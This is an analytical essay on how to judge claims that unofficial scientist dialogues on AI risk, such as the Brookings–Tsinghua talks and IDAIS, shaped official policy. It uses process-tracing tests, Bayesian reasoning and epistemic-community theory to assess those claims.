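# Tracing the Influence of Scientist Dialogues on Official AI Policy

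## Scientist dialogues and the official texts they hope to shape

Since 2019, AI researchers, policy scholars and former officials from the United States, China and other countries have met outside official channels to discuss the dangers of AI. They talk about weapons that choose their own targets, attacks that AI makes easier, and systems that people can no longer direct or stop. The organisers hope governments will take up what the participants agree on, and some organisers believe governments already have.

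Colin Kahl made such a claim at a Brookings webinar on 10 January 2025. Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, was by then leading the American side of one of these dialogues. According to the automated transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he said that his group had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that in Lima the previous November "Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to a glossary of AI terms that the American and Chinese teams had published a few months earlier.

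The Chinese partners have been more reserved. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same events, and Sun Chenghao's chapter presents the Lima consensus as the work of the two presidents, with no credit to the unofficial talks. Kahl himself named two events in the order they happened and left his listeners to draw any link between them. It is unclear whether the dialogue influenced the presidents, and where evidence of that influence would be found.

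### Who meets, and under what rules

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official and take place between governments. Track II talks are unofficial policy discussions among people who do not represent their governments, often scientists, scholars and former officials. Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials. A scientist dialogue is a Track II or Track 1.5 meeting in which researchers play a leading role.

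Kahl's dialogue is a Track II on AI in national security between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said at the webinar that the idea came from a July 2019 forum where Brookings approached the centre's chair, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that the organisers feared an arms race between two governments that hardly spoke to each other about AI. They chose a bilateral format because, in Meserole's reading of the Cold War, norms on nuclear weapons had emerged between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries.

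By January 2025 the teams had met 11 times, in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. Xiao and colleagues counted 14 meetings by June 2026. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have funded the work. Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round.

The teams used three devices to get past set speeches:

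- Before the early rounds each side circulated memos, including one on how AI systems fail.
- Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the war games, wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at meetings in person Americans and Chinese played on the same team.
- A working group built the glossary. For its first six terms, "autonomous weapons systems" among them, the teams compared the definitions that agencies in each country had already published and did not try to write a common one.

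Little of this reached the public at first. Meserole said that the teams had agreed at the outset to keep quiet and published nothing for a few years. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from the weeks before the first official talks in May 2024, explains that discretion would help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. In the same commentary, the organisers already reported a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Kahl spoke of was on paper before the presidents met in Lima.

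The public can now read the glossary, three reports on terminology, project reports from each side and occasional commentaries, but not who argued what in which round. Such rules are common in unofficial diplomacy. Brookings runs another dialogue, the Forum for Cooperation on AI, under the Chatham House rule, according to an editor's note in its *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That rule lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so an official who picks up an idea at such a meeting may be unable to credit its source.

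The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) take almost the opposite approach, holding short meetings of famous participants that end with a public statement. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. It took place at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a sympathetic article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, confuses the meeting with an official event, placing it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit the next month.

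Four more meetings followed. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI development, meaning capabilities or behaviours that nobody may develop or allow. They agreed on emergency preparedness and verification in Venice in September 2024, and on the danger of deceptive AI in Shanghai in July 2025. In London in April 2026, they turned to terrorists and criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports.

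The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, organises IDAIS with local partners, including the Beijing Academy of AI and, in Venice, the Berggruen Institute. Most signatories are professors, but some work for companies. The founder of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing statement. A few signatories work for public authorities, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, who signed in Venice, so IDAIS sits somewhere between Track II and Track 1.5. Fu Ying signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Because she and Berggruen are involved in both dialogues, an official who picked up an idea from this circle might not know which dialogue it came from.

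IDAIS publishes its statements in full, with the signatories' names, but keeps its conversations private. It also tends not to name the officials the scientists meet.

### Five things called influence

The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, wrote in its 2025 report that Track II statements, including those from Ditchley and Beijing, "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". Its footnote cites a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues on promising topics for US–China dialogues, not the record of any negotiation. "Informed" is also vague, and could mean that a negotiator read a statement, copied a phrase from it, or changed position because of it. People who say that a dialogue influenced policy can mean any of five things.

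1. Access to officials. The scientists get a hearing from people in government. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a post by FAR.AI, of which the Safe AI Forum was then a project, gives a plain case. On the second day in Beijing the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organiser's own account, and the post does not name the officials, but the claim is modest and easy to believe.
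2. A place on the agenda. Governments discuss a subject that they would otherwise have left out. Before the official talks of 2024 the Brookings organisers published a list of subjects for them, from accidental escalation to attacks on hospitals and power grids, help with pathogens, and deepfakes. If the diplomats had added deepfakes after reading that list, the dialogue would have shaped the agenda, even if the talks settled nothing.
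3. Wording in a text. Drafters take over a phrase or a proposal. In April 2026 the IDAIS scientists in London warned that AI could help attackers shut down electrical grids, financial markets and air traffic control. Three months later the chair of the World AI Conference in Shanghai issued an official statement, which Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026) prints. It names finance, power, communications and transport as infrastructure that frontier AI may threaten. Had a drafter worked from the London text, that would be influence on wording. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, since almost anyone listing critical infrastructure would start with banks and power stations.
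4. A changed decision. A government chooses something that it would not have chosen without the dialogue. Lima would be an example if one of the presidents had meant to leave nuclear weapons out, and agreed to the sentence because the unofficial talks had shown that the other side would accept it.
5. Changed conduct. People on the ground act differently. A military that drops a plan to automate part of its launch chain has changed its conduct. A president who restates what his forces already do has changed nothing of the kind.

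Claims further down this list matter more and are harder to prove. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, because officials can listen with enthusiasm and then do nothing, and a phrase can enter a declaration that no ministry acts on. Kahl's sentence concerns a text and perhaps a decision. Forrest's praise, which also covered keeping humans in charge in future wars, came closer to a claim about conduct.

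Dialogues might even change conduct without changing any official text. Meserole thought the early memos were the most useful thing the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote. They showed each side that the other understood how AI systems fail. In his view, this weakened the argument, then made by people who wanted to rush military AI into service, that caution was pointless because the rival was ignoring the risks. If he is right, the dialogue had an effect that comparing official documents will not reveal. But he offered only his own recollection as evidence, and such an effect would be very hard to confirm from outside.

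### Routes into government

Each kind of influence requires a transfer, in which an idea, a contact or a piece of information passes from an unofficial dialogue into official policymaking. Briefings are the most direct route. The IDAIS scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai, and in Venice they presented their statement to a group of policymakers. A briefing leaves records on both sides, such as diaries, notes and sometimes a thank-you letter, although a government may keep its records closed for a long time.

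Published statements can reach policymakers without any meeting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, is addressed to states, and anyone in a ministry could have read it. This makes its influence hard to trace, because a drafter can borrow from a public text without leaving any record of having read it.

Some participants in the dialogues take posts in official processes. Bengio, who convened IDAIS, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. He and his fellow experts had full discretion over the content, while 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) described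 the report as material for diplomats at the India AI Impact Summit. By June 2026, 91 parties, including the United States and China, had endorsed that summit's declaration, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026). Bengio thus has a route to the summits outside IDAIS. Kahl moved in the opposite direction, bringing a senior Pentagon official's knowledge into the unofficial talks.

Intelligence reporting is the route outsiders are least likely to see. An intelligence service may question a scientist after a trip or report on what the other delegation said. An idea from the dialogue can then reach a policymaker in a classified summary that hides its source.

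Ideas also flow from governments to dialogues. The glossary teams started from official definitions, so an official text may match the glossary because both draw on earlier official texts. Some governments also run the scientists' meetings themselves. In May 2026 Singapore organised its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). When a government has called a meeting to stimulate investment in safety research, its later support for that research is weak evidence that the scientists persuaded it.

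The main dates, with unofficial and official events side by side, run as follows.

| Date | Unofficial dialogue | Official meeting or text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First Brookings–Tsinghua round | | Brookings |
| 18–20 October 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley Park | | ITU |
| November 2023 | | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Computer Weekly |
| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi endorse official US–China talks on AI | Brookings |
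| 18 February 2024 | Ninth Brookings–Tsinghua round, Munich | | Brookings |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | | *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* |
| May 2024 | | First official US–China talks on AI, Geneva | Xiao and colleagues |
| August 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua glossary | | Brookings |
| 8 September 2024 | IDAIS statement, Venice | | IDAIS |
| 16 November 2024 | | Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Xiao and colleagues |
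| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | | organisers' account |
| February 2026 | | AI Impact Summit declaration, New Delhi | Sina |
| 17–19 April 2026 | IDAIS, London | | Tsinghua AIR |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to launch official talks on AI | Xiao and colleagues |
| 17 July 2026 | | Chair's statement, World AI Conference, Shanghai | Xinhua |

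## How process tracing tests a claim of influence

A list of dates shows which meetings came before which official texts. To find out whether a meeting influenced a text, political scientists use process tracing. They work out the steps that a causal claim about a single case implies, then check whether each step left the evidence it should have. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett, quoted on the evaluation methods website BetterEvaluation, described it as using archives, interviews and other sources to see whether the process a theory implies appears in the case. Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, who wrote a textbook on the method, distinguish testing a mechanism already proposed from searching a case for an unknown one. Judging an organiser's claim is mostly testing, because the organiser has already said what caused what.

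According to BetterEvaluation's summary of an article by James Mahoney, process tracing tests can help establish that an initial event happened, that a later outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. The organiser of a dialogue can often prove the event and the outcome with two press releases, but the causal link is harder to prove.

### The steps between a meeting and a policy

In an invented example, a scientist dialogue proposes in March that governments warn each other of a serious AI accident within 48 hours. In November one of the governments publishes a policy with a 48-hour rule, and the organisers say their dialogue changed the policy. If they are right, five things happened in order, and each should have left a trace.

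| Step | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|
| Someone voices the idea at the dialogue | Agenda, session notes or a joint statement, with a date |
| A participant adopts it | A difference between what the participant wrote or said before March and afterwards |
| It reaches an official | Diary entry, briefing note, email, trip report |
| The official uses it | Talking points, an options paper, comments on a draft |
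| The text changes | Successive drafts, with the rule appearing only after the official had the idea |

Organisers can usually document the first of these themselves. The adoption step is harder to document, because delegates often arrive with their ideas already formed. If the delegate had proposed a 48-hour rule in an article the year before, the ministry might have heard of it without the dialogue. This is why Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, insists on carefully describing single moments before explaining change. An analyst who wants to show that a delegate changed their mind needs to know what the delegate thought in February.

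Stephen Van Evera of MIT explains in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* that a general theory may be sound and still not explain a particular case. Researchers therefore need to check the intervening events, as well as the cause and the outcome, and confirm that they happened at the right time and place. For example, if an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by setting off global fires, there should be soot in sediment of the right age all over the world. Similarly, even if unofficial talks sometimes change policy, a particular policy may have had another origin.

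Long chains are also less probable than they feel. Suppose the dialogue's published statement settles the first step, and an analyst gives each of the other four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps happened. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the claim as a whole is more likely false than true even though each step is likely.

### Four kinds of test

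How much a piece of evidence matters depends on what Van Evera calls the certainty and uniqueness of the prediction it tests. A prediction is certain if the evidence must turn up when the claim is true, and unique if nothing else would produce that evidence. Combining the two properties gives four tests.

A straw-in-the-wind test gives only weak evidence for or against a claim. For example, a delegate's visit to the ministry in June is a little more likely if the dialogue influenced the policy, but delegates visit ministries for many reasons, and an idea can also reach a ministry by email, without a visit. Van Evera thinks most of the predictions historians work with are this weak.

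A hoop test has high certainty and low uniqueness, so a claim must pass it to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. In the invented case, the 48-hour rule should be missing from every draft the ministry wrote before the dialogue first discussed the rule. If a January draft already contains it, the claim is seriously weakened. If no early draft contains it, the ministry could still have thought of the rule by itself in July.

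A smoking-gun test has high uniqueness and low certainty. An example would be a dated note from the drafter attributing the 48-hour figure to the dialogue's paper. Such a note would be very unlikely to exist without influence. But drafters seldom write such notes, and ministries keep most of those confidential, so failing to find one barely weakens the claim.

A doubly decisive test combines high certainty with high uniqueness. Van Evera's example is a bank's security camera, which identifies the robbers and clears everyone else. The policy equivalent would be a complete register in which the ministry logged every proposal and its source. It would show whether the rule came from the dialogue or from some other body. Such records are rare. Collier adds, following Bennett, that several weaker tests can together achieve the same result if they support one explanation and eliminate the others.

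Which label a test gets depends on what the analyst already knows. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a suspect named Simpson is timid and the victim died from a savage blow. Simpson fails a hoop test if timid people never strike such blows, but if they seldom do, his timidity is only a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect. Similarly, a January policy draft that already contains the rule rules out influence from the March dialogue only if nobody had circulated the idea among the delegates before the meeting.

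### From tests to probabilities

The four tests are special cases of a rule about probability that goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, sets out what the rule requires. The analyst needs a prior, meaning the probability of the claim before seeing the new evidence, and two further numbers: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

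posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the prior for the invented claim is 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst might think a search would turn up the drafter's note with probability 0.20 if the dialogue supplied the rule and 0.01 if it did not. The second probability is above zero because an official might credit the scientists out of politeness. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. If the note turns up, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 20 = 5, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

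The probability that a search finds nothing is 0.80 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. The ratio is about 0.81, so finding nothing lowers the odds that the claim is true from 0.25 to 0.20, and the probability from 20% to about 17%.

With a hoop test, by contrast, failing is more informative than passing. Suppose the probability of passing is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. The probability of failing is then 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false, a ratio of 0.1, so failing lowers the claim's probability from 20% to about 2%. Passing raises it only to about 32%. The next table adds illustrative numbers for the other two tests, using the same 20% prior throughout.

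| Test | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Claim after finding it | Claim after searching and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 83% | 17% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 96% | 1% |

Several things follow from the arithmetic that are easy to miss in words.

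- The number for a false claim does most of the work in a smoking-gun test. If polite officials credit scientists wrongly 5% of the time instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the same note lifts the claim to only 50%.
- Weak evidence can add up. Four independent straws, each with a ratio of 1.5, would take the claim from 20% to about 56%. If all four go back to one email from the organisers, they count once, and the claim stays at 27%.
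- A hoop test for one explanation is a smoking-gun test for its denial, as Bennett notes. The January draft that nearly sinks the claim of influence is strong evidence that the rule came from somewhere else.
- Evidence that fits a claim can still lower it, if it fits a rival better. Suppose the ministry published its policy two days after the dialogue ended. An organiser might point to the speed of the response. But ministries seldom clear a policy in two days, so the timing fits better with a text that was ready before the scientists sat down.

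Bennett also applies the rule in reverse, to check whether people's beliefs match their evidence. Someone who first gave the claim a 20% probability and now gives it 95% has moved from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 19 to 1. To justify that change, the evidence must be 76 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and few organisers could name evidence that strong.

Failing to find evidence weakens a claim only if the search was thorough. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, repeats an example from Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, who edited a standard book on process tracing. Feeling in a pocket and finding no change is good evidence that the pocket has none, because the hand can reach all of it. A ministry's website holds only a small part of its files. If the rest are closed, an analyst who finds nothing on the website has learned nothing, so the claim should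 stay at 20%. Van Evera gives the example of the Holocaust. If Hitler ordered it, one would probably expect to find a written order. Historians have found none, but they agree that he gave the order.

### Where the prior comes from, and whether to use numbers at all

No one can look up the 20% prior. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, suggest in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017) that analysts can use background knowledge, give every hypothesis an equal prior, or try several priors and see how far the answer moves. With the drafter's note, a sceptic who starts at 5% ends at about 51%, while somebody who starts at 50% ends at about 95%. They still disagree, but both have moved a long way in the same direction. An analyst can also report only the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own priors. Fairfield and Charman (2018),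 in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, trace this approach to earlier work in Bayesian statistics.

Fairfield and Charman also measure evidence in decibels. Ten decibels stand for a likelihood ratio of 10, twenty for 100 and thirty for 1,000. The scale matters because people are bad at judging large ratios. In Bennett's worked example, a smoking gun has a probability of 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, and finding it raises the claim's probability from 40% to 73%. Fairfield and Charman point out that this is only 6 decibels, which they call noticeable but too weak for the name "smoking gun." They would reserve the word "decisive" for about 30 decibels. The drafter's note provides 13.

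Bennett reports that Beach and Pedersen think explicit calculation is impractical and fear that it gives a false impression of precision. Fairfield and Charman accept much of this. When they worked through one case study in full, their appendix grew longer than the original article, which had covered that case and three others. They also think that formal analysis adds little when the evidence is overwhelming or weak, and is most valuable when scholars disagree. For example, two people may draw different conclusions from the same drafter's note because one thinks officials often flatter scientists and the other thinks they seldom do. If both state their numbers, they can see that they need to investigate how often officials flatter scientists.

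Bennett wrote in 2014 that no scholar had yet carried out a full process-tracing study with explicit priors. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), he welcomed a book by Fairfield and Charman on how to do one, and recommended it even to people who prefer to reason informally.

### Naming the rivals

An analyst can't say how probable the evidence would be if a claim were false, because the claim could be false in too many ways. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a glove found at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is the owner's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it, but strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. So the analyst should name the rival explanations and compare the claim with each.

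For the 48-hour rule the rivals might be these:

- The ministry worked out the rule alone.
- The ministry took it from another official body, such as a regulator with a similar rule for cyberattacks.
- The ministry had the idea first and briefed the delegate, who carried it to the dialogue.
- A serious accident prompted both the scientists and the ministry. The scientists' proposal and the policy would then share a common cause.

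Finding the delegate's memo in the ministry's files would be strong evidence against the idea that the ministry worked alone, but almost no evidence against the idea that the ministry briefed the delegate, since a briefed delegate would write the same memo.

Fairfield and Charman use a study of Chile to show how much the choice of rival explanation matters. In 2005 the right-wing opposition accepted the abolition of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that it did so because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign, and it feared losing votes if it refused. Two rival explanations are that Chile's party system is consensual and that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose from the reform.

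Informants from the governing coalition said that the opposition had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield and Charman weighted this evidence at 30 decibels against the party-system explanation, because the party system had been just as consensual in the years when the measure failed. They weighted it at only 3 decibels against the explanation based on the supporters' interests, because those interests could have shifted since the earlier defeats.

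Fairfield and Charman next considered interviews in which a finance ministry official and the former president both told Fairfield that the challenge had worked. Of their evidence, this is the closest to what dialogue organisers offer, because the people claiming influence would get the credit for it. They gave it 10 decibels against each rival. They trusted these informants and thought them well placed to know, but noted that the government would have had reasons to tell this flattering story even if it were false. They counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence, since a president and his finance officials talk to each other and probably share an account of why they won.

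In general, the analyst should treat testimony as the fact that a particular person said a particular thing. Beach and Pedersen would judge separately whether the statement is accurate. Fairfield and Charman reply that its accuracy depends on which hypothesis is true, so the analyst should ask how likely this person would be to say it under each hypothesis. When the head of a foundation credits a dialogue that the foundation pays for, the statement is perhaps twice as likely if the dialogue had an effect as if it did not. That would raise the probability of a claim from 20% to 33%. A drafter who gives away credit for their own work has less reason to make it up, so the ratio should be higher than two.

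Listing rival explanations also lets researchers reason by elimination. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes rules out the human suspects and concludes that the horse killed its trainer, though Collier rates the direct evidence for this as mostly straws in the wind. Elimination works there because the list of suspects is complete. Outsiders who study a ministry can seldom be sure their list is complete, and they may be unable to rule out that an idea reached the drafter through a classified report.

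### Whether the change would have come anyway

Suppose the ministry opens its files, and they show that the delegate took the idea from the dialogue and briefed an official, who then wrote the 48-hour figure into the draft. This would establish that the dialogue passed on the idea, but not whether it changed the policy.

Whether and how a dialogue influenced a rule depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the dialogue. The ministry might have adopted the same rule in the same month, because its own staff were about to propose it. It might have adopted the rule a year later, after an accident. Or it might have written a rule with different wording, such as "promptly" or "within three days". In the second case the dialogue changed the date, and in the third it changed the wording.

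Nobody can rerun the year without the dialogue, so a claim about what would have happened needs its own support. Van Evera observes that every prediction about how history would have gone rests on a theory, whether or not the analyst states it. The claim that the ministry would never have thought of a 48-hour rule, for example, relies on a theory about where ministries get their ideas. It helps to state that theory and then check whether ministries in countries without delegates at the dialogue adopted similar rules, whether the ministry's plan for the year included any kind of notification rule, and whether another adviser had the same idea and the same access.

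A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it. A contributing cause helped produce the outcome, though something else might have produced it otherwise. Bennett gives the example of a sneeze, which may come from a cold, an allergy, bright light or some mixture of them, so evidence of bright light does not rule out a cold. The *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article, drawing on Sherry Zaks, also notes that rival explanations need not exclude each other. A dialogue and a ministry's own analysis could both have contributed to the rule.

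Bayes's rule in the form above does need hypotheses that exclude each other. Fairfield and Charman meet this requirement by defining each hypothesis by how much each cause contributed. The analyst compares "almost entirely the dialogue", "mostly the dialogue", "both about equally", and so on down to "almost entirely the ministry", instead of "the dialogue did it" and "the ministry did it". They admit that the boundaries between these hypotheses are hard to draw.

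A dialogue can influence a rule without being necessary for it, as a rough calculation shows. If the chance of a notification rule was 90% with the dialogue and 70% without it, and the dialogue could not have prevented a rule, then 90 of 100 such cases with a dialogue would end with a rule, and 70 of those would have had one anyway. The dialogue would have made the difference in 20 of the 90, or about 22%. Even with a perfect paper trail from the meeting to the text, an organiser would probably be wrong to say that there would have been no rule without the dialogue.

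### Order in time

When files are closed, analysts fall back on evidence that anyone can collect, and the easiest to collect is the order of events. A cause has to come before its effect, so the order of events is a hoop test, which means that failing it rules a claim out but passing it doesn't prove the claim. Van Evera's rooster, for example, crows before every sunrise but doesn't cause it.

When dialogues are held regularly, a meeting shortly before a policy is only weak evidence of influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have met about once every six months, so any government publication on military AI probably came within six months after a round. With several dialogues running at once, the time since the last meeting tends to be shorter still. The likelihood ratio for "a meeting came shortly before the policy" is therefore close to 1.

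Publication dates can also mislead. A text published in November may have existed as a draft in February, before the March meeting that supposedly inspired it. Participants in a dialogue may also have shared an idea in a memo or over dinner before any public statement. Researchers need to compare the date the idea first became available to the drafter with the date it first entered a draft, but outsiders often know neither date.

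### Shared wording

Text-reuse software looks for passages that two documents share. A simple version splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, three words, then divides the number of shared runs by the number of different runs across both documents. Suppose a dialogue's statement reads "states should keep humans able to shut down advanced AI systems", and a ministry later writes that "operators must remain able to shut down advanced AI systems". The first sentence contains nine three-word runs and the second contains eight. They share five, from "able to shut" to "advanced AI systems", out of twelve different runs, so the score is 5/12, or 0.42. A program can search thousands of pages and find pairs like this that a reader would miss.

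If the ministry instead wrote that "people must always retain the power to switch off powerful AI", the idea would be the same but the score would be zero. Officials often rewrite borrowed material in their own house style, so a low score is weak evidence that they didn't borrow an idea. The problem is worse across languages. To compare an English statement with a Chinese policy, the analyst has to translate one of them first, and the score then depends on whether the translator chooses "shut down" or "switch off".

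High scores can also mislead, because the shared wording may come from a third document, such as a UN resolution or an earlier government paper. Official texts are full of stock phrases that have no single source. The software also cannot show the direction of copying, which matters for texts built on official definitions, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary.

Shared wording is strong evidence of influence when it is unusual. Two texts that both mention "human control" may be unrelated. Independent drafting is unlikely if both contain the same odd figure, the same mistake, or the same ten items in the same arbitrary order. Even then, the analyst has to show that the dialogue's text came first and that no common source contains the shared detail.

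### Getting what one asked for

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what it got. Lobbying researchers use it because it requires only a list of requests and the final policy, not access to private meetings. If a dialogue makes ten recommendations and a government adopts six, its preference attainment is 60%.

The figure measures agreement, which can have causes other than the dialogue. Suppose that four of the six matching recommendations were already in the government's plan before the dialogue met. Then only six of the ten recommendations asked for anything new, and the government adopted two of those, or a third. It may have been moving toward even those two for its own reasons. If a group that never met any officials made a similar list and also had a third of its new requests adopted, the dialogue's score is no evidence that the meetings helped.

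Groups also choose their requests partly based on what they think they can get. This is a particular problem with scientist dialogues, where some participants are former officials who know what their governments will accept. The delegates drop whatever either government would refuse before both delegations sign a proposal, so a high score may show only that they judged their governments well.

The method can also understate influence. Unless the analyst weights the recommendations, one on the date of a holiday counts as much as one on nuclear launch. It also misses cases where a group prevented a policy. If the scientists talked a ministry out of a dangerous plan that it had never announced, neither their list of requests nor the published policy would show it.

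## Why dialogues and policy can change together without one causing the other

A scientist dialogue warns of a danger, and some months later a government does the same. Political scientists have a theory of how the first event could bring about the second. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, described networks of recognised experts that he called epistemic communities. Their members share four things:

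- principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and which policies would lead to which results
- notions of validity, or standards for deciding what counts as knowledge
- a common policy enterprise, in which they apply their skills to a set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

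Other groups have only some of these features. Economists as a profession share methods but not political goals, though the Keynesians among them might qualify as an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a goal but have no agreed body of knowledge behind it. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on.

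On this account, experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials who don't understand a problem may not know what their country's interest in it is, so the experts who explain the problem also help define that interest. Haas adds that officials often seek advice only after a crisis or shock, because institutions otherwise keep to their habits. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the crisis.

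In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) accepts that officials may call on experts more often after a crisis but doubts that greater uncertainty makes officials more likely to follow the advice. She expects the expert community's cohesion to matter more, and would measure it by how members train, how often they meet, and how much they share professional norms and a culture.

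Haas's account makes claims of influence hard to test. It predicts that experts will sway governments just after a shock, which is also when governments are most likely to act on their own. A new policy that follows both a shock and a dialogue would therefore fit the theory equally well whether or not anyone in government had listened to the scientists.

### Whether AI safety researchers are such a community

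In the main empirical study of the AI safety community, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advising, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They traced these ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's existence. They concluded that these overlapping circles had merged into one epistemic community, and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to it for solutions.

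They define a community by shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, which is a looser definition than Haas's. They also studied a particular social world, and a Chinese computer scientist who signs an IDAIS statement might not belong to it, so their finding does not show whether the people at the dialogues form a community.

The dialogue scientists probably pass the test on values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the report of the meeting that Singapore's government organised, argues that treating AI as a race between great powers serves no nation's people. But many researchers who are not very worried about catastrophe would agree.

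Shared causal beliefs are harder to find. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts the public argument over AI risk into three camps. One thinks artificial general intelligence could cause a catastrophe and wants technical research and global containment. Accelerationists think regulation is premature and would help geopolitical rivals. Critical scholars reject both visions of the future and want to focus now on surveillance, the exploitation of workers and racial bias.

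If an analyst counts only the first camp as the expert community, its members share causal beliefs almost by definition, but officials can find equally credentialed experts who disagree. If the community includes all AI experts, its members no longer share causal beliefs. Haas observed that when experts split into contending factions, issues have tended to be decided more on their political merits than their technical ones. Cross gives the example of cholera, where governments could agree on international sanitary guidelines only after scientists settled, in the late 1890s, whether microbes or foul vapours caused the disease.

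Complete agreement may be too much to expect. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American arms control community of the Cold War was a collection of factions with common ground against their rivals. The IDAIS signatories also fit that description.

The scientists' shared standards of evidence are also weaker than those of, say, atmospheric chemists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which draws on Ahmed and colleagues, notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy. It proposes a code that would require researchers to document their claims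 so that outsiders could challenge them, which a field with settled tests of validity would need less.

The policy aim depends on the subject. The Singapore report records agreement on what researchers should study, which is easier to get than agreement on what governments should forbid. On military AI, which is the subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's concept to AI researchers and thought it fitted, partly because they could reach top decision makers. But it also reported doubts about whether the experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat what the arms controllers had done, and suggested that the network in favour of working with militaries might prove more cohesive.

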